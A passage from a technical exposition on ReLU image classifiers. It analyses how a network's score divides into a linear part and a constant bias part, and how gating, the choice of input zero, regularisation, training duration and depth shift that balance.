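On MNIST, the linear part accounts for nearly all of the prediction, while on ImageNet the constant part alone reproduced the full ResNet-50's prediction for about 65% of 10,000 validation images. Li and colleagues attribute the large constant parts to batch normalisation, since the convolutions in the ImageNet networks had no biases. Their MNIST networks had no batch normalisation, but MNIST is also a much easier task, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of batch normalisation from that of task difficulty.

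Accuracy on the task does not determine the balance between the constant and linear parts either. The CIFAR-10 network of Wang, Zhou and Bilmes and the VGG-16 of Li and colleagues were about equally accurate, at 90.9 and 91.2%. The linear part was the better classifier in the first network, while the constant part was better by 48 points in the VGG-16. These measurements, from 2019 and 2023, were made on convolutional networks, so they are weak evidence about the balance in today's vision transformers, whose normalisation layers change the arithmetic as described earlier.

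### How a constant can classify

A number that is constant within each region can still separate classes if it differs between regions. Consider a network with one input and two units:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2).

Below 1 both units are off and the score is 0. Above 2 both are on, their slopes cancel and the score is 1. At x = 0.5 and at x = 3 the linear part is 0, so the constant part, which is 0 at one and 1 at the other, accounts for the entire difference between them. (Between 1 and 2 the linear part is x and the constant part is −1.)

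The image affects the constant part, b(x), only through the activation pattern. The accuracy of b(x) is therefore a lower limit on how well images can be classified from their patterns alone, and a method designed for this may do much better. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) wrote each pattern as a string of 0s and 1s and classified it by the labels of the most similar strings. This method was 98.6 to 99.5% accurate on the patterns of five convolutional networks trained on MNIST. In the two MNIST networks that Li and colleagues tested, the constant parts classified only 16 and 18% of images correctly. The networks were different, but the contrast suggests that the activation pattern can contain nearly all the information about the class even when b(x) is a poor classifier.

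He and colleagues also found that almost every training image was in its own linear region, so the "constant" part can take about as many values across a dataset as there are images. But in fully connected networks trained on MNIST, random inputs occupied fewer than a fifth as many regions as there were inputs.

High accuracy from the patterns does not prove that the gates do most of the work, because the units in the last layers may simply reflect a class that the network has already computed. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, tried to separate the gates from the weights. Their analysis follows paths that start at one input coordinate and pass through one unit in each layer. In a fully connected ReLU network without biases, the score is a sum over all such paths:

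score = Σ (input value × gates along the path × weights along the path).

A path contributes nothing to the score if any of its gates is closed. Two networks of the same shape can learn the gates and the weights separately. A gating network receives the image and determines which units are on. A weight network then computes the score, using those gates in place of its own ReLUs.

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary small convolutional network reached 80.3% accuracy. When researchers copied its gates, froze them and trained new weights from scratch, accuracy was 79.7%. With gates from an untrained network, it was 67.1%. Gates copied after ten passes through the training data gave 72%, and gates copied later did steadily better. The researchers concluded that almost all the useful information is in the gates. Learning good gates does account for most of the gap between 67.1% and 80.3%, but the results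 don't show that the gates are sufficient, because the network with the new weights still received the image.

In *Explicitising the Implicit Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks via Duality*, Lakshminarayanan, Singh and Rajkumar (2022) gave the weight network a vector of ones instead of the image, so the image could affect the score only by switching gates. Compared with the ordinary networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 93.6% to 93.4% for VGG-16 and from 94.0% to 93.9% for ResNet-110. Both still reached 93.5% when the gates were applied to the layers in a shuffled order.

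If the gates are strictly on or off, the output of such a network is constant within each region of the gating network, just as b(x) is. A piecewise constant function is therefore enough to classify these images. This doesn't show that the constant part of an ordinary network is enough, because Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained the weights specifically to work without the image. The gating network also needs slopes of its own to determine which units are on.

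Those decisions can be fairly simple. In *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021), Lakshminarayanan and Singh removed the ReLUs from the gating network, so that each gate only tests which side of a flat boundary the image is on. These networks kept more than 83.5% of the performance of standard ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On easy tasks, the gates may need hardly any training. *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (2019) proposed a unit with two weight vectors, one that sets whether the unit is on and another that sets its value. Lakshminarayanan and Singh found that such units with random, untrained gates reached 96.0% on MNIST, compared with 98.1% for an ordinary network.

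The review by Wang, Zhang and colleagues cites the accuracy of the constant part, b(x), on CIFAR-100 as a reason to divide it among the pixels. The gate experiments make a stronger case for explaining why particular units switched on. Dividing b(x) does not explain this, because methods such as bias backpropagation take the gates as given.

### What a network uses and what the task needs

A network can rely heavily on its biases even if another network could do the same task without them. To tell these cases apart, we have to distinguish between dropping b(x) from the scores, setting a trained network's bias parameters to zero, and training a network without biases from the start.

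The first two differ because biases also help to set the gates. In the two-unit network from earlier,

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) + 1,

the input (0.25, 0.5) turns the first unit off and the second on. The linear part is 0.25, the constant part is 0.5 and the score is 0.75. Dropping the constant part leaves 0.25. Setting all three biases to zero switches both units, and the score becomes 1.5.

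A network trained without biases can learn different weights, so it may lose less accuracy than a trained network whose constant part is dropped. In the CIFAR-10 results of Wang, Zhou and Bilmes, dropping the constant part of a trained network lowered accuracy by 19.4 points, while training without biases lowered it by 3.9. On Fashion-MNIST the losses were 18.6 and 0.6 points. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that removing the biases before training lowered the accuracy of ImageNet networks only marginally. It describes this as somewhat surprising given earlier claims about the importance of biases, and suggests that the networks learn to compensate by some kind of averaging across layers. But the result is consistent with the earlier measurements, which showed that trained networks used their biases, not that the task required them.

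In 2020, Grabska-Barwińska set the biases of over 20 published ImageNet classifiers to zero without retraining them. This ruined most of them, and every network it ruined used batch normalisation. The six without batch normalisation were AlexNet, CaffeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and two versions of Inception V1. Five of these lost less than 1% of accuracy, and the sixth slightly more.

In these six, setting the biases to zero multiplied all the logits for an image by roughly the same factor, always below 1. The order of the classes therefore stayed nearly the same, but the softmax probabilities became less certain. Three of the six, the two VGGs and one version of Inception V1, also tolerated pixel values up to 100 times as large as the originals. This is consistent with biases having little effect on the order of the classes, because scaling up an image's pixel values doesn't change the order of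 the logits in a ReLU network without biases.

Batch-normalised networks are probably so fragile because they subtract averages. If a unit's values usually lie far from zero compared with their spread, subtracting the average centres them, so the unit is on for some images and off for others. Without the subtraction, the unit may be on for every image or off for every image, and then its gate carries no information. Removing the subtraction then does damage by changing gates as well as by removing offsets.

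These networks can still learn to work without biases. When Grabska-Barwińska gradually removed the biases, ResNet-50 kept over 99% of its performance and VGG-16 recovered completely. She describes the role of biases in modern classifiers as mostly superficial.

That is a fair description of what ImageNet classification needs, but it is misleading about the original ResNet-50, which fails when its biases are set to zero. The retrained network has different weights, and therefore different slopes, so a complete linear explanation of its score does not explain the original network's score. An explanation of why the original classified an image as a gazelle still has to account for its constant part.

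### Where the input's zero lies

The split between the two parts also depends on where we set the input's zero, a choice unrelated to the classifier's behaviour. For the two-unit network at (1, 0.5), measuring inputs from (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 0) changes the linear part from 2.5 to 0.5 and the constant part from −1.5 to 0.5. A more distant zero has a much larger effect.

| At the same point | Zero at (0, 0) | Zero at (0.5, 0.5) | Zero at (100, 100) |
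|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear part | 2.5 | 0.5 | −397.5 |
| Constant part | −1.5 | 0.5 | 398.5 |
| Gradient×input | (1, 1.5) | (0.5, 0) | (−99, −298.5) |
| Slope | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Change in score if x₂ rises by 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The constant part makes up half of this network's score only in the middle column. When the zero is far from the input, the two parts can each be hundreds of times larger than the score and nearly cancel.

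Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, made this into a test for explanation methods. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST digits whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. They then constructed a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. If m is the vector added to every image, here −1 at each pixel, the second network keeps all the weights of the first and replaces each first-layer bias β with

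β − w·m,

where w contains the weights of that unit. The new bias exactly cancels the shift. For corresponding images, the two networks therefore have the same activations, outputs and gradients, and both classify 98.3% of the digits correctly. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should explain both networks in the same way, a requirement they call input invariance.

Gradient maps passed this test, but gradient×input failed because it assigns no attribution to an input whose value is 0. MNIST digits, for example, are white on black. In the first encoding, black is 0, so the background receives no attribution. In the second, white is 0, so fully white strokes receive none and the background receives nearly all the attribution.

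Integrated gradients passed the test with a black image as the baseline, because black moved from 0 to −1 along with the digits, and failed with a baseline of zeros. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern to every image instead of a uniform shift, it failed with both baselines, because a uniform image no longer corresponded to the original baseline. Adding the pattern to the baseline too moves the whole path with the images and leaves the attributions unchanged. Integrated gradients can therefore pass the test for any shift, but only if the user knows what the shift was.

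One can choose the shift to produce a particular map s. If wᵢ is the slope at pixel i, adding sᵢ/wᵢ − xᵢ to that pixel makes its gradient×input value equal sᵢ, provided wᵢ is not zero. Kindermans and colleagues used a shift based on a hand-drawn cat to force a misleading attribution for a digit.

Gradient×input gives no credit to inputs whose value is zero, which is easier to defend for some data than for others. On MNIST, black means no ink, so it makes sense to give the background no credit. This is harder to defend for photographs, where black is a colour like any other and can be the main evidence for a class. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour, gradient×input gives no credit to a patch of exactly that colour, however much the classifier depends on it.

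Kindermans and colleagues suggest standardising the data as a partial remedy. *Transferable XAI* (2026) does something similar in explanations for lay users. It measures each feature from its average, because an intercept is hard to interpret when an input of zero is meaningless. The explanation then describes how the case differs from the average case. For a single linear model this has a clear meaning, because the new intercept is the model's output for the average case.

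In a ReLU network, the intercept is the local affine function's value at zero, which can differ from the network's score there. The two-unit network has an intercept of −1.5 at (1, 0.5), but its score at (0, 0) is 0.5, because (0, 0) lies in another region. The same problem arises when pixels are measured from the average image, unless that image lies in the same region as the image being explained or on that region's border.

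The accuracies at the beginning of this section depend on the choice of zero too. Measuring inputs from c instead of zero adds w·c to the constant part of each class and subtracts it from the linear part. Because w differs between classes, this can change which class has the highest value in each part. The pretrained ImageNet networks that Li and colleagues tested take images with an average colour subtracted. Pixels close to that colour contribute little to the linear part, which may be one reason its accuracy was so low. Two such sets of results are comparable only if both use the same zero for pixels.

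Experiments that set biases to zero have the same weakness. After the move to (0.5, 0.5), the two-unit network becomes

f = 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5) + 1

in the new coordinates, and the first unit's bias has disappeared. Setting the remaining biases to zero gives a score of 0.5 at the example point, whereas setting all the biases to zero in the old coordinates gives 2.5. A network without biases is therefore a restricted model relative to a particular zero, and subtracting the average image before training changes the restriction.

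Some measures stay the same under a shift, including the activation pattern, the distance to the nearest region boundary, the slope and the slope's length (or norm). The length is about 3.16 in every column of the table, but it depends on the units. Storing pixels as values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides the slope by 255, though the classifier treats every image as before. This change of units doesn't affect the linear and constant parts, which do change under a shift.

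The change in the score over a stated distance stays the same when the input's units or zero point change, provided that one describes the distance in terms of the image, for example as a tenth of the range from black to white. It also includes the effect of any gates that switch along the way. Lowering both coordinates of (1, 0.5) by 0.5 reduces the two-unit network's score from 1 to 0, whereas the slope alone predicts a fall to −1.

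## How regularisation shifts the balance

Training data alone do not determine how a score divides into its linear and constant parts. Suppose that a network has one input and two training points, x = −1 with target −1 and x = 1 with target 1. The line f(x) = x fits both points exactly, and so does the plateau function

f(x) = −1 + 4·ReLU(x + 0.25) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.25),

which equals −1 up to x = −0.25, climbs with a slope of 4 and stays at 1 from x = 0.25 onwards. At x = 1, the line has a slope of 1, a linear part of 1 and a constant part of 0. The plateau function has a slope of 0 there, so its linear part is 0 and its constant part is 1. Gradient×input credits x with the whole score of the line and with none of the score of the plateau function, although the two always have the same sign and would therefore classify every input alike. The plateau function is an extreme case of the saturation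 that Wang and colleagues describe.

Regularisation partly determines which of these functions training finds. It is usually a penalty that training minimises together with the prediction error. Some methods penalise the size of the slope, others how much the slope changes nearby, and others the weights.

### Penalties on the size of the slope

Drucker and Le Cun proposed double backpropagation in 1992. For an image x with label y, it minimises

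L(x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²,

where L is the prediction loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For classifiers, L is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

In the two-point example, f is the logit for the positive class, and the logit for the other class is 0. At x = 1 both functions give the correct class a probability of 0.73. The squared gradient of the loss is 0.07 for the line and 0 for the plateau function, so the penalty favours the plateau. But training can also reduce the penalty by making the network more confident, even if the logit becomes steeper. The line f(x) = 5x has a squared loss gradient of only 0.001, because it already gives the correct class a probability of 0.993 and the loss can hardly fall further.

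Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, varied λ and measured the linear and constant parts separately. They trained 16 fairly shallow networks on MNIST with λ between 10 and 180,000, and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven values between 10⁴ and 10⁷. For each image they studied the gap between the logit of the predicted class and that of its closest rival. If the gap has slope g and constant part β, the local affine function reaches a tie between the two classes at a distance of |g·x + β|/‖g‖. Etmann and colleagues call this distance the linearised robustness, and they split it with the triangle inequality:

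|g·x + β|/‖g‖ ≤ |g·x|/‖g‖ + |β|/‖g‖.

They then calculated the linear part's share of the right-hand side. For a single image, ‖g‖ cancels, which leaves the size of the linear part divided by the sum of the sizes of both parts. For the two-unit network at (1, 0.5), with its score as the gap, this share is 2.5/(2.5 + 1.5), or about 0.63.

On ImageNet, the linear share rose from below 0.55 in the least robust model to almost 0.85 in the most robust. On MNIST, the linear part dominated under weak regularisation, and its share fell sharply as the penalty grew. Another measure, the median size of the linear part relative to the median size of the gap, moved in the same directions. It rose from about 40% to almost 100% on ImageNet. On MNIST it stayed close to 100% until the median linearised robustness reached about 2.4, and then dropped below 50%. (The sentence with the ImageNet percentages names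 MNIST, but this is evidently a slip, since the figure's caption and the next paragraph contradict it.)

The directions of these changes are more trustworthy than the exact values. For any single image, the linear part's size relative to the gap cannot be smaller than its share of the two parts' combined size, because the parts may partly cancel, which makes the gap smaller than that combined size. The starting values on ImageNet seem to break this rule, with a size relative to the gap of 40% and a share of nearly 0.55, presumably because the medians combine different images.

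Regularisation can shift the balance either way. The linear part of the gap equals ‖g‖·‖x‖ times the cosine of the angle between the slope g and the image x. If a penalty shortens g, training can maintain the gap by turning g towards x, which increases the linear part, or by enlarging the constant part. The linear part can never exceed ‖g‖·‖x‖, so once the linearised robustness is greater than ‖x‖, the constant part has to supply the rest of the gap.

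Etmann and colleagues conjecture that on ImageNet, where an accurate classifier has to be very nonlinear, the penalty forced the network to become more linear. MNIST is a simple problem, so those networks were nearly linear to begin with, and lower slopes then required larger constant parts. These starting points agree with the measurements of Li and colleagues, whose MNIST networks relied on the linear part and whose ResNet-50 relied mostly on the constant part. But the two experiments also differ in network depth, training method and the scale of the pixel values, any of which could contribute to the contrast. Etmann and colleagues used only one kind of penalty and recommend testing others.

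A function can have low slopes at the data and still have a decision boundary nearby. At x = 1 the plateau function has infinite linearised robustness, yet its boundary is at 0, the same place as the line's. Any function that fits the two points must have an average slope of 1 between them, so flattening it at the data makes it steeper elsewhere. Etmann and colleagues compared the linearised robustness of 1,000 images with the smallest change that an attack algorithm needed to alter the prediction. The two were closely correlated for both an ImageNet model and an MNIST model, which is evidence that the low slopes were not confined to tiny flat spots around the images.

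A slope penalty can also apply to selected inputs only. In the thesis *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), annotators mark pixels that should not matter, and the penalty applies only to the gradient at those pixels. This is the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all classes. For two classes with a logit gap of slope g, it equals (1 − 2p)g, where p is the probability of the predicted class, so its size approaches ‖g‖ as the network becomes confident. The gradient of the ordinary loss for a correct prediction is −(1 − p)g, which approaches zero. The thesis's penalty therefore continues to restrain the logits of a confident network, while double backpropagation, which penalises the loss gradient, has little effect on them.

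One experiment in the thesis used small images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. Ordinary training always produced the corner rule. With a penalty on the corner gradients, the network switched to the top-row rule, even when only 50 images (0.2% of the dataset) were annotated, as long as every training batch included some of them. In principle, a network could satisfy this penalty by being flat in the corner pixels at the training images while still using those pixels to set its gates, as the plateau function does with x. The switch suggests that this did not happen here. When the penalty covered both rules, accuracy fell to chance, but according to the thesis, a penalty this strong makes the accuracy hard to interpret.

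Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to raise the loss as much as possible, also affects the slope. If the loss is linear around x, a change δ raises it by ∇L·δ. The worst change of length ε raises it by ε‖∇L‖, so training on that change is the same as adding ε‖∇L‖ to the loss as a penalty. If the limit ε applies to each pixel separately, the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. For a loss with slope (1, 3) and ε = 0.1, the two penalties are 0.32 and 0.4. *Structured Gradient based Interpretations via Norm Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) uses this duality between the norm that limits the changes and the norm of the gradient to choose limits that lead to sparser gradient maps.

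When the loss is not linear over the whole distance ε, adversarial training also depends on the function's behaviour beyond the local region. In the two-point example, changes of up to 0.5 can give the line an error of 0.5 but leave the plateau function's error at 0. Changes of more than 0.75 from x = 1 reach the steep middle section, so a plateau has to be wide to be useful.

### Penalties on changes in the slope

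A steep function can still be easy to describe. Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2020), point out that a linear model with large coefficients changes quickly, yet a linear explanation describes it perfectly. For explanations, they argue, what matters is the part of the function that a linear approximation misses. One measure of this is the linearisation error

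|f(x + δ) − f(x) − w(x)·δ|,

which is zero for every affine function, steep or flat. In a ReLU network, the error comes entirely from crossing borders between regions, so a penalty on the bending of such a network has to compare points some distance apart.

Penalising this error can widen the affine piece around x without making it flat, but it may not determine the balance between the linear and constant parts. Within 0.5 of x = 1, the line and the plateau function are both exactly affine, so both have zero error. If the neighbourhood extended below x = 0.25, only the line would still have zero error.

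Qin and colleagues proposed a local linearisation method in 2019 to make networks robust to adversarial changes. Plumb and colleagues object that its penalty relies on the gradient at x, which does not adapt to neighbourhoods of different sizes. Their own method, ExpO, fits a new linear function to the neighbourhood at every training step:

1. It draws random points around the training input.
2. It computes the network's predictions at those points.
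3. It fits a linear function to the predictions by least squares.
4. It adds the mean squared error of that fit to the training loss, multiplied by a chosen strength.

Whether the fitted function has an intercept affects the balance. With an intercept, step 3 fits the line and the plateau function equally well at the points 0.5 and 1.5. Without one, as in the published algorithm, the best fit to the plateau function is 0.8x, with a mean squared error of 0.2, while the fit to the line is still exact. A penalty without an intercept would therefore discourage constant parts, unless the inputs include an extra coordinate that always equals 1, which is a common way to write an intercept.

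Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on tabular datasets about houses, wines, songs and other subjects. They explained the networks with LIME, which fits a linear model to predictions at perturbed inputs, and with a related method. ExpO reduced the errors of the linear explanations by at least about 25%, and often by more than half. For one house, the error of LIME's explanation fell from 1.15 to 0.02. Prediction accuracy improved on three of the regression datasets and was similar on the rest. Participants in a user study also found it easier to use the explanations to change a prediction. Ordinary L1 and L2 penalties, which add the absolute values or the squares of the weights to the loss, had no comparable effect on the explanations.

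These datasets have between 7 and 102 features. The full method needs at least as many sample points as features, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of features, so it is impractical for photographs with over 100,000 pixel values. A version that needs less computation varies one randomly chosen feature at a time. For MNIST digits, Plumb and colleagues used a different penalty, which limits how much the output varies around the input. This penalty flattens the function, so it belongs with the slope penalties even though it is also called ExpO.

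Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, built the linear form into the network itself. In its simplest version, a self-explaining network computes

f(x) = θ(x)·x,

where a neural network produces the coefficients θ(x) and the explanation consists of those coefficients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave out an offset. The form guarantees nothing by itself, because any function can take it at every x other than zero, for example with θ(x) = f(x)·x/‖x‖². They therefore add a penalty on

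‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)‖,

which is small when the coefficients agree with the slope.

This penalty limits the constant part directly. Since b(x) = f(x) − ∇ₓf(x)·x and f(x) = θ(x)·x,

|b(x)| = |(θ(x) − ∇ₓf(x))·x| ≤ ‖x‖·‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)‖.

If the coefficients match the slope exactly, the constant part is zero. In the two-point example, both functions have a coefficient of 1 at x = 1. The line also has a slope of 1, so its penalty is 0, but the plateau function has a slope of 0, so its penalty is 1. The method selects the line, whereas a slope penalty selects the plateau function and a penalty on local bending may allow both. If the network also had an offset that varied with the input, that offset could reintroduce a constant part.

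For images, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola replace the pixels with a few learned concepts h(x), such as a type of pen stroke, so that f(x) = θ(x)·h(x). The penalty then compares the slope of f with θ(x) multiplied by the derivatives of the concepts. If they match exactly, f is locally linear in the concepts, but as a function of the pixels it can still have a constant part, because the concepts may have one. Plumb and colleagues report that ExpO produced a significantly more accurate model than a self-explaining network, though a slightly less interpretable one. When they strengthened ExpO until the accuracies matched, its model was much more interpretable, but they judged this by measures close to the one ExpO optimises.

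### Penalties on the weights

Weight decay adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by λ/2, to the loss. It usually exempts the biases, as in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (Helmbold and Long, 2017). That exemption can shift the balance towards the constant part. Suppose we multiply every weight matrix of an L-layer network by a, and no gate switches. The linear part passes through all L matrices, so it is multiplied by aᴸ. The contribution of the biases in layer l passes only through the matrices above that layer, so it is multiplied by aᴸ⁻ˡ. With a = 0.9 and L = 10, the linear part shrinks to 0.35 of its original size, the contribution of the first layer's biases shrinks to 0.39, and that of the last layer's biases doesn't change.

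Larger changes also switch gates. For the two-unit network at (1, 0.5), halving all the weights lowers the first unit's input to −0.25 and switches it off. This leaves a linear part of −0.125 and a constant part of 0.75. With fixed gates, they would have been 0.625 and −0.25. As weights shrink and biases do not, the biases increasingly determine which units are on, whatever the input.

The balance does not shift if the biases shrink in proportion to the accumulated scaling of the weights. Helmbold and Long prove that multiplying the biases of layer l by the product of the factors applied to the weight matrices up to and including that layer rescales the output without changing any gate. In the example, that product is aˡ, so each bias contribution changes by a factor of aᴸ⁻ˡ·aˡ = aᴸ, just like the linear part, and the shares stay the same. They also stay the same in a network without biases,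 which has no constant part.

Real weight decay works against the prediction loss, which resists the shrinking. Helmbold and Long solve a case with one hidden layer, a squared loss, and a dataset in which half the examples are an input x with target 1 and the other half are the zero input with target 0. Let r be the length of x. If 2λ is greater than r, the only optimum has all weights at zero and an output bias of 1/2. For smaller λ, a solution that uses one hidden unit has a linear part of 1 − 2λ/r and a constant part of λ/r at x. For r = 1 this gives:

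| Strength λ | Linear part | Constant part | Output at x (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The constant part that grows here is the same for both inputs, so it does not help distinguish them. A constant part that separates classes has to differ between regions, and the steep slopes between those regions require large weights. In the two-point example, the one-unit network −2 + ReLU(x + 2) equals the line everywhere above −2, and its squared weights add up to 2. For any network with one hidden layer that computes the plateau function, they add up to at least 16. Weight decay can therefore increase the share of a bias common to all inputs while discouraging the plateaus that a slope penalty encourages.

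*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on two-dimensional inputs at several strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay gave a smaller Lipschitz constant, which is the function's maximum rate of change anywhere, including between training points.

Batch normalisation removes much of the direct effect of shrinking weights. If the weights before a normalisation layer halve, so do the values entering it, their average μ and their standard deviation σ. Once the stored statistics have caught up, the normalised values are the same as before, apart from the effect of the small constant that prevents division by zero, so the linear and constant parts do not change either. In the earlier example with γ = 1, σ = 2, μ = 6 and β = 0.5, halving the weights gives σ = 1 and μ = 3, and the effective bias β − γμ/σ is still −2.5. Shrinking γ, however,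 reduces the layer's slope and the offset −γμ/σ by the same factor but leaves β alone, so a 10% reduction changes the effective bias from −2.5 to −2.2. The scaling rule for ordinary networks is therefore of little use for a ResNet, where the result depends on whether weight decay applies to γ and β.

### Dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen inputs and hidden activations to zero at each training step and scales up the others to compensate. For a single linear unit, its effect on the two parts follows from a short calculation. If each input has an even chance of being dropped, the term wᵢxᵢ becomes either 0 or 2wᵢxᵢ. The average output stays the same, but the expected squared error rises by

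Σᵢ (wᵢxᵢ)²,

the sum of the squared gradient×input values. A linear part of 1 that rests on one coordinate costs 1, whereas the same total divided equally among four coordinates costs 0.25. The bias costs nothing, because dropout never removes it. Dropout thus penalises a linear part that depends on few inputs, and it depends on the choice of zero in the same way as gradient×input does.

Dropout's effect is less predictable in deep networks, where Helmbold and Long show that the dropout penalty can be negative and depends on the labels as well as the weights. They also prove that multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing another's by the same constant leaves the penalty unchanged, provided that the biases are adjusted to match. Unlike weight decay, dropout therefore does not penalise the size of individual weight matrices.

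Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, compared dropout with L1 and L2 penalties on three time-series datasets. They replaced the inputs that a saliency map ranked highest with average values and measured the effect on the network's prediction. When they replaced individual time points, maps from networks trained with a small amount of dropout did better than those from networks trained with L1 or L2 penalties, on all three datasets. When they replaced stretches of consecutive time points, L2 penalties helped on two datasets and L1 penalties on all three.

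Löffler and colleagues expected such a difference, reasoning that dropout makes a network rely less on individual features, while weight penalties lead it to learn fewer features. The calculation for a linear unit supports their view of dropout. But they used only two random seeds, and their network contained batch normalisation, which complicates the effect of weight penalties. They also did not separate the linear and constant parts, so their experiment cannot show whether a shift between the two caused the differences between maps.

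### Flat regions that form during training

A network's output can become flat without any explicit penalty. *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) trained networks with one hidden layer on purely random labels. The weights decayed to zero in networks without biases. When the networks had biases, the weights did not vanish, but the ReLUs stopped firing for any input, so the output equalled the last bias and the slope was zero everywhere. This case is artificial because noise contains nothing to learn, but it shows that biases can change how a network becomes flat.

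Useful classifiers may also become flatter near the data if trained for long enough. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) describes findings by Humayun and colleagues from 2024 that late in training, the number of linear regions near the data drops sharply while robustness to adversarial changes improves. Networks that went through this drop tended to be nearly piecewise constant, like the plateau function. Patel and Montúfar link this to neural collapse, in which the last-layer activations of all training images in a class become almost identical.

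Patel and Montúfar reproduced the drop in regions and offered a theory of it. They define local complexity as the average density of region borders around the data when random noise is added to the biases. A hidden unit adds more to local complexity at a given input if its pre-activation changes steeply there and the noise is likely to move its border to that input. They prove that local complexity is an upper bound on the function's total variation, which measures how much the output changes across the data.

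A function with few borders isn't necessarily flat, since an affine function has none and can be arbitrarily steep. The noise connects having few borders with being flat because it can move any unit's border to any input, if only with a tiny probability. Even a unit whose border is far away therefore adds to the local complexity in proportion to its steepness. Patel and Montúfar also prove that low-rank weight matrices, which combine their inputs in only a few independent ways, keep local complexity down.

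The theory makes it plausible that the slope near the data shrinks as training simplifies the network, but it does not predict how much of a logit ends up in the constant part. If the slope does shrink, two copies of a network with the same regulariser and nearly the same accuracy could split their logits between the constant and linear parts quite differently, just because one trained for longer.

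## How depth shifts the balance

Two networks can also divide the same score differently because one has more layers. For a network with n weight matrices, multiplying out the gates as before gives

b(x) = G₁c₁ + G₂c₂ + … + Gₙ₋₁cₙ₋₁ + cₙ,

where Gₗ = WₙDₙ₋₁Wₙ₋₁ ⋯ Wₗ₊₁Dₗ. The later gated weight matrices carry each layer's biases forward to the logits, and the linear part, G₁W₁x, passes through all of them. An extra layer therefore multiplies the linear part and every existing bias contribution by the same gated matrix, and then adds biases of its own.

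Adding a bias can make the constant part smaller. At (1, 0.5), the two-unit network has a linear part of 2.5 and a constant part of −1.5. Suppose its output passes through one more ReLU, a weight of 0.5 and a bias of 0.3. The linear part becomes 1.25 and the constant part becomes −0.75 + 0.3 = −0.45. The linear part's share of the combined sizes rises from 63% to 74% because the new bias happens to have the opposite sign to the old constant part. To find the effect of depth itself, we have to average over many networks.

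### The balance in a random network

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied networks with random weights and very wide layers. In their model, the weights of a layer with N inputs have mean zero and variance σw²/N, and the biases have mean zero and variance σb². Let q(l) be the average squared value of the numbers entering the units of layer l. They derived a recursion for q(l) that applies to any activation function, and Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, used the same recursion. A ReLU sets half of the values to zero on average, so for ReLU networks it reduces to

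q(l) = (σw²/2)·q(l−1) + σb².

One more argument separates the linear and constant parts. Write the number entering a unit as u + v, where u is its linear part and v its constant part. Reversing the signs of the unit's incoming weights and bias reverses the signs of u and v, and switches the unit from on to off or from off to on. The reversed values are just as likely as the originals, so u² has the same average for units that are on as for units that are off. Closing the gates of the units that are off therefore removes half of the total u², and likewise half of the total v². If U and V are the averages of u² and v², then

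U(l) = (σw²/2)·U(l−1)

V(l) = (σw²/2)·V(l−1) + σb².

The product uv averages to zero, so U + V = q. With a = σw²/2, the solution after n layers is

V/U = (σb²/U(1))·(1 + 1/a + 1/a² + … + 1/aⁿ⁻¹),

with one term for the biases of each layer, starting from the first. The table gives the linear share, U/(U + V), when U(1) = 1 and σb² = 0.1.

| Layers | σw² = 1 | σw² = 2 | σw² = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
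| 1 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 77% | 83% | 86% |
| 10 | 1% | 50% | 77% |
| 50 | almost 0% | 17% | 77% |

The middle column uses the standard weight variance for initialising ReLU networks. At this variance, the linear part keeps the same average size at every depth, and its share falls only because each layer adds more bias. With smaller weights, the linear part also shrinks, and the last few layers supply most of the constant part. Weight decay pushes a network towards this case because it usually shrinks weights but not biases. With larger weights, both parts grow so quickly that the biases of later layers hardly matter, and the linear part's share levels off.

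Schoenholz and colleagues found that the variance of the gradient changes by a constant factor per layer, which is again σw²/2 for ReLU. The two factors must be equal because the linear part is the slope times a fixed input.

A large constant part in such a network need not contain any information about the input. Poole and colleagues showed that when this factor is below 1, any two inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. With σw² = 1, the constant part and the score of a deep network are therefore both almost the same for every input. In the trained classifiers, by contrast, the constant parts classified most images correctly.

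These figures are for random weights and depend on the assumed bias variance. Many networks start training with all biases at zero. Without normalisation, the linear share is then 100% at any depth, and any constant part that appears later must come from training.

### Normalisation and residual connections

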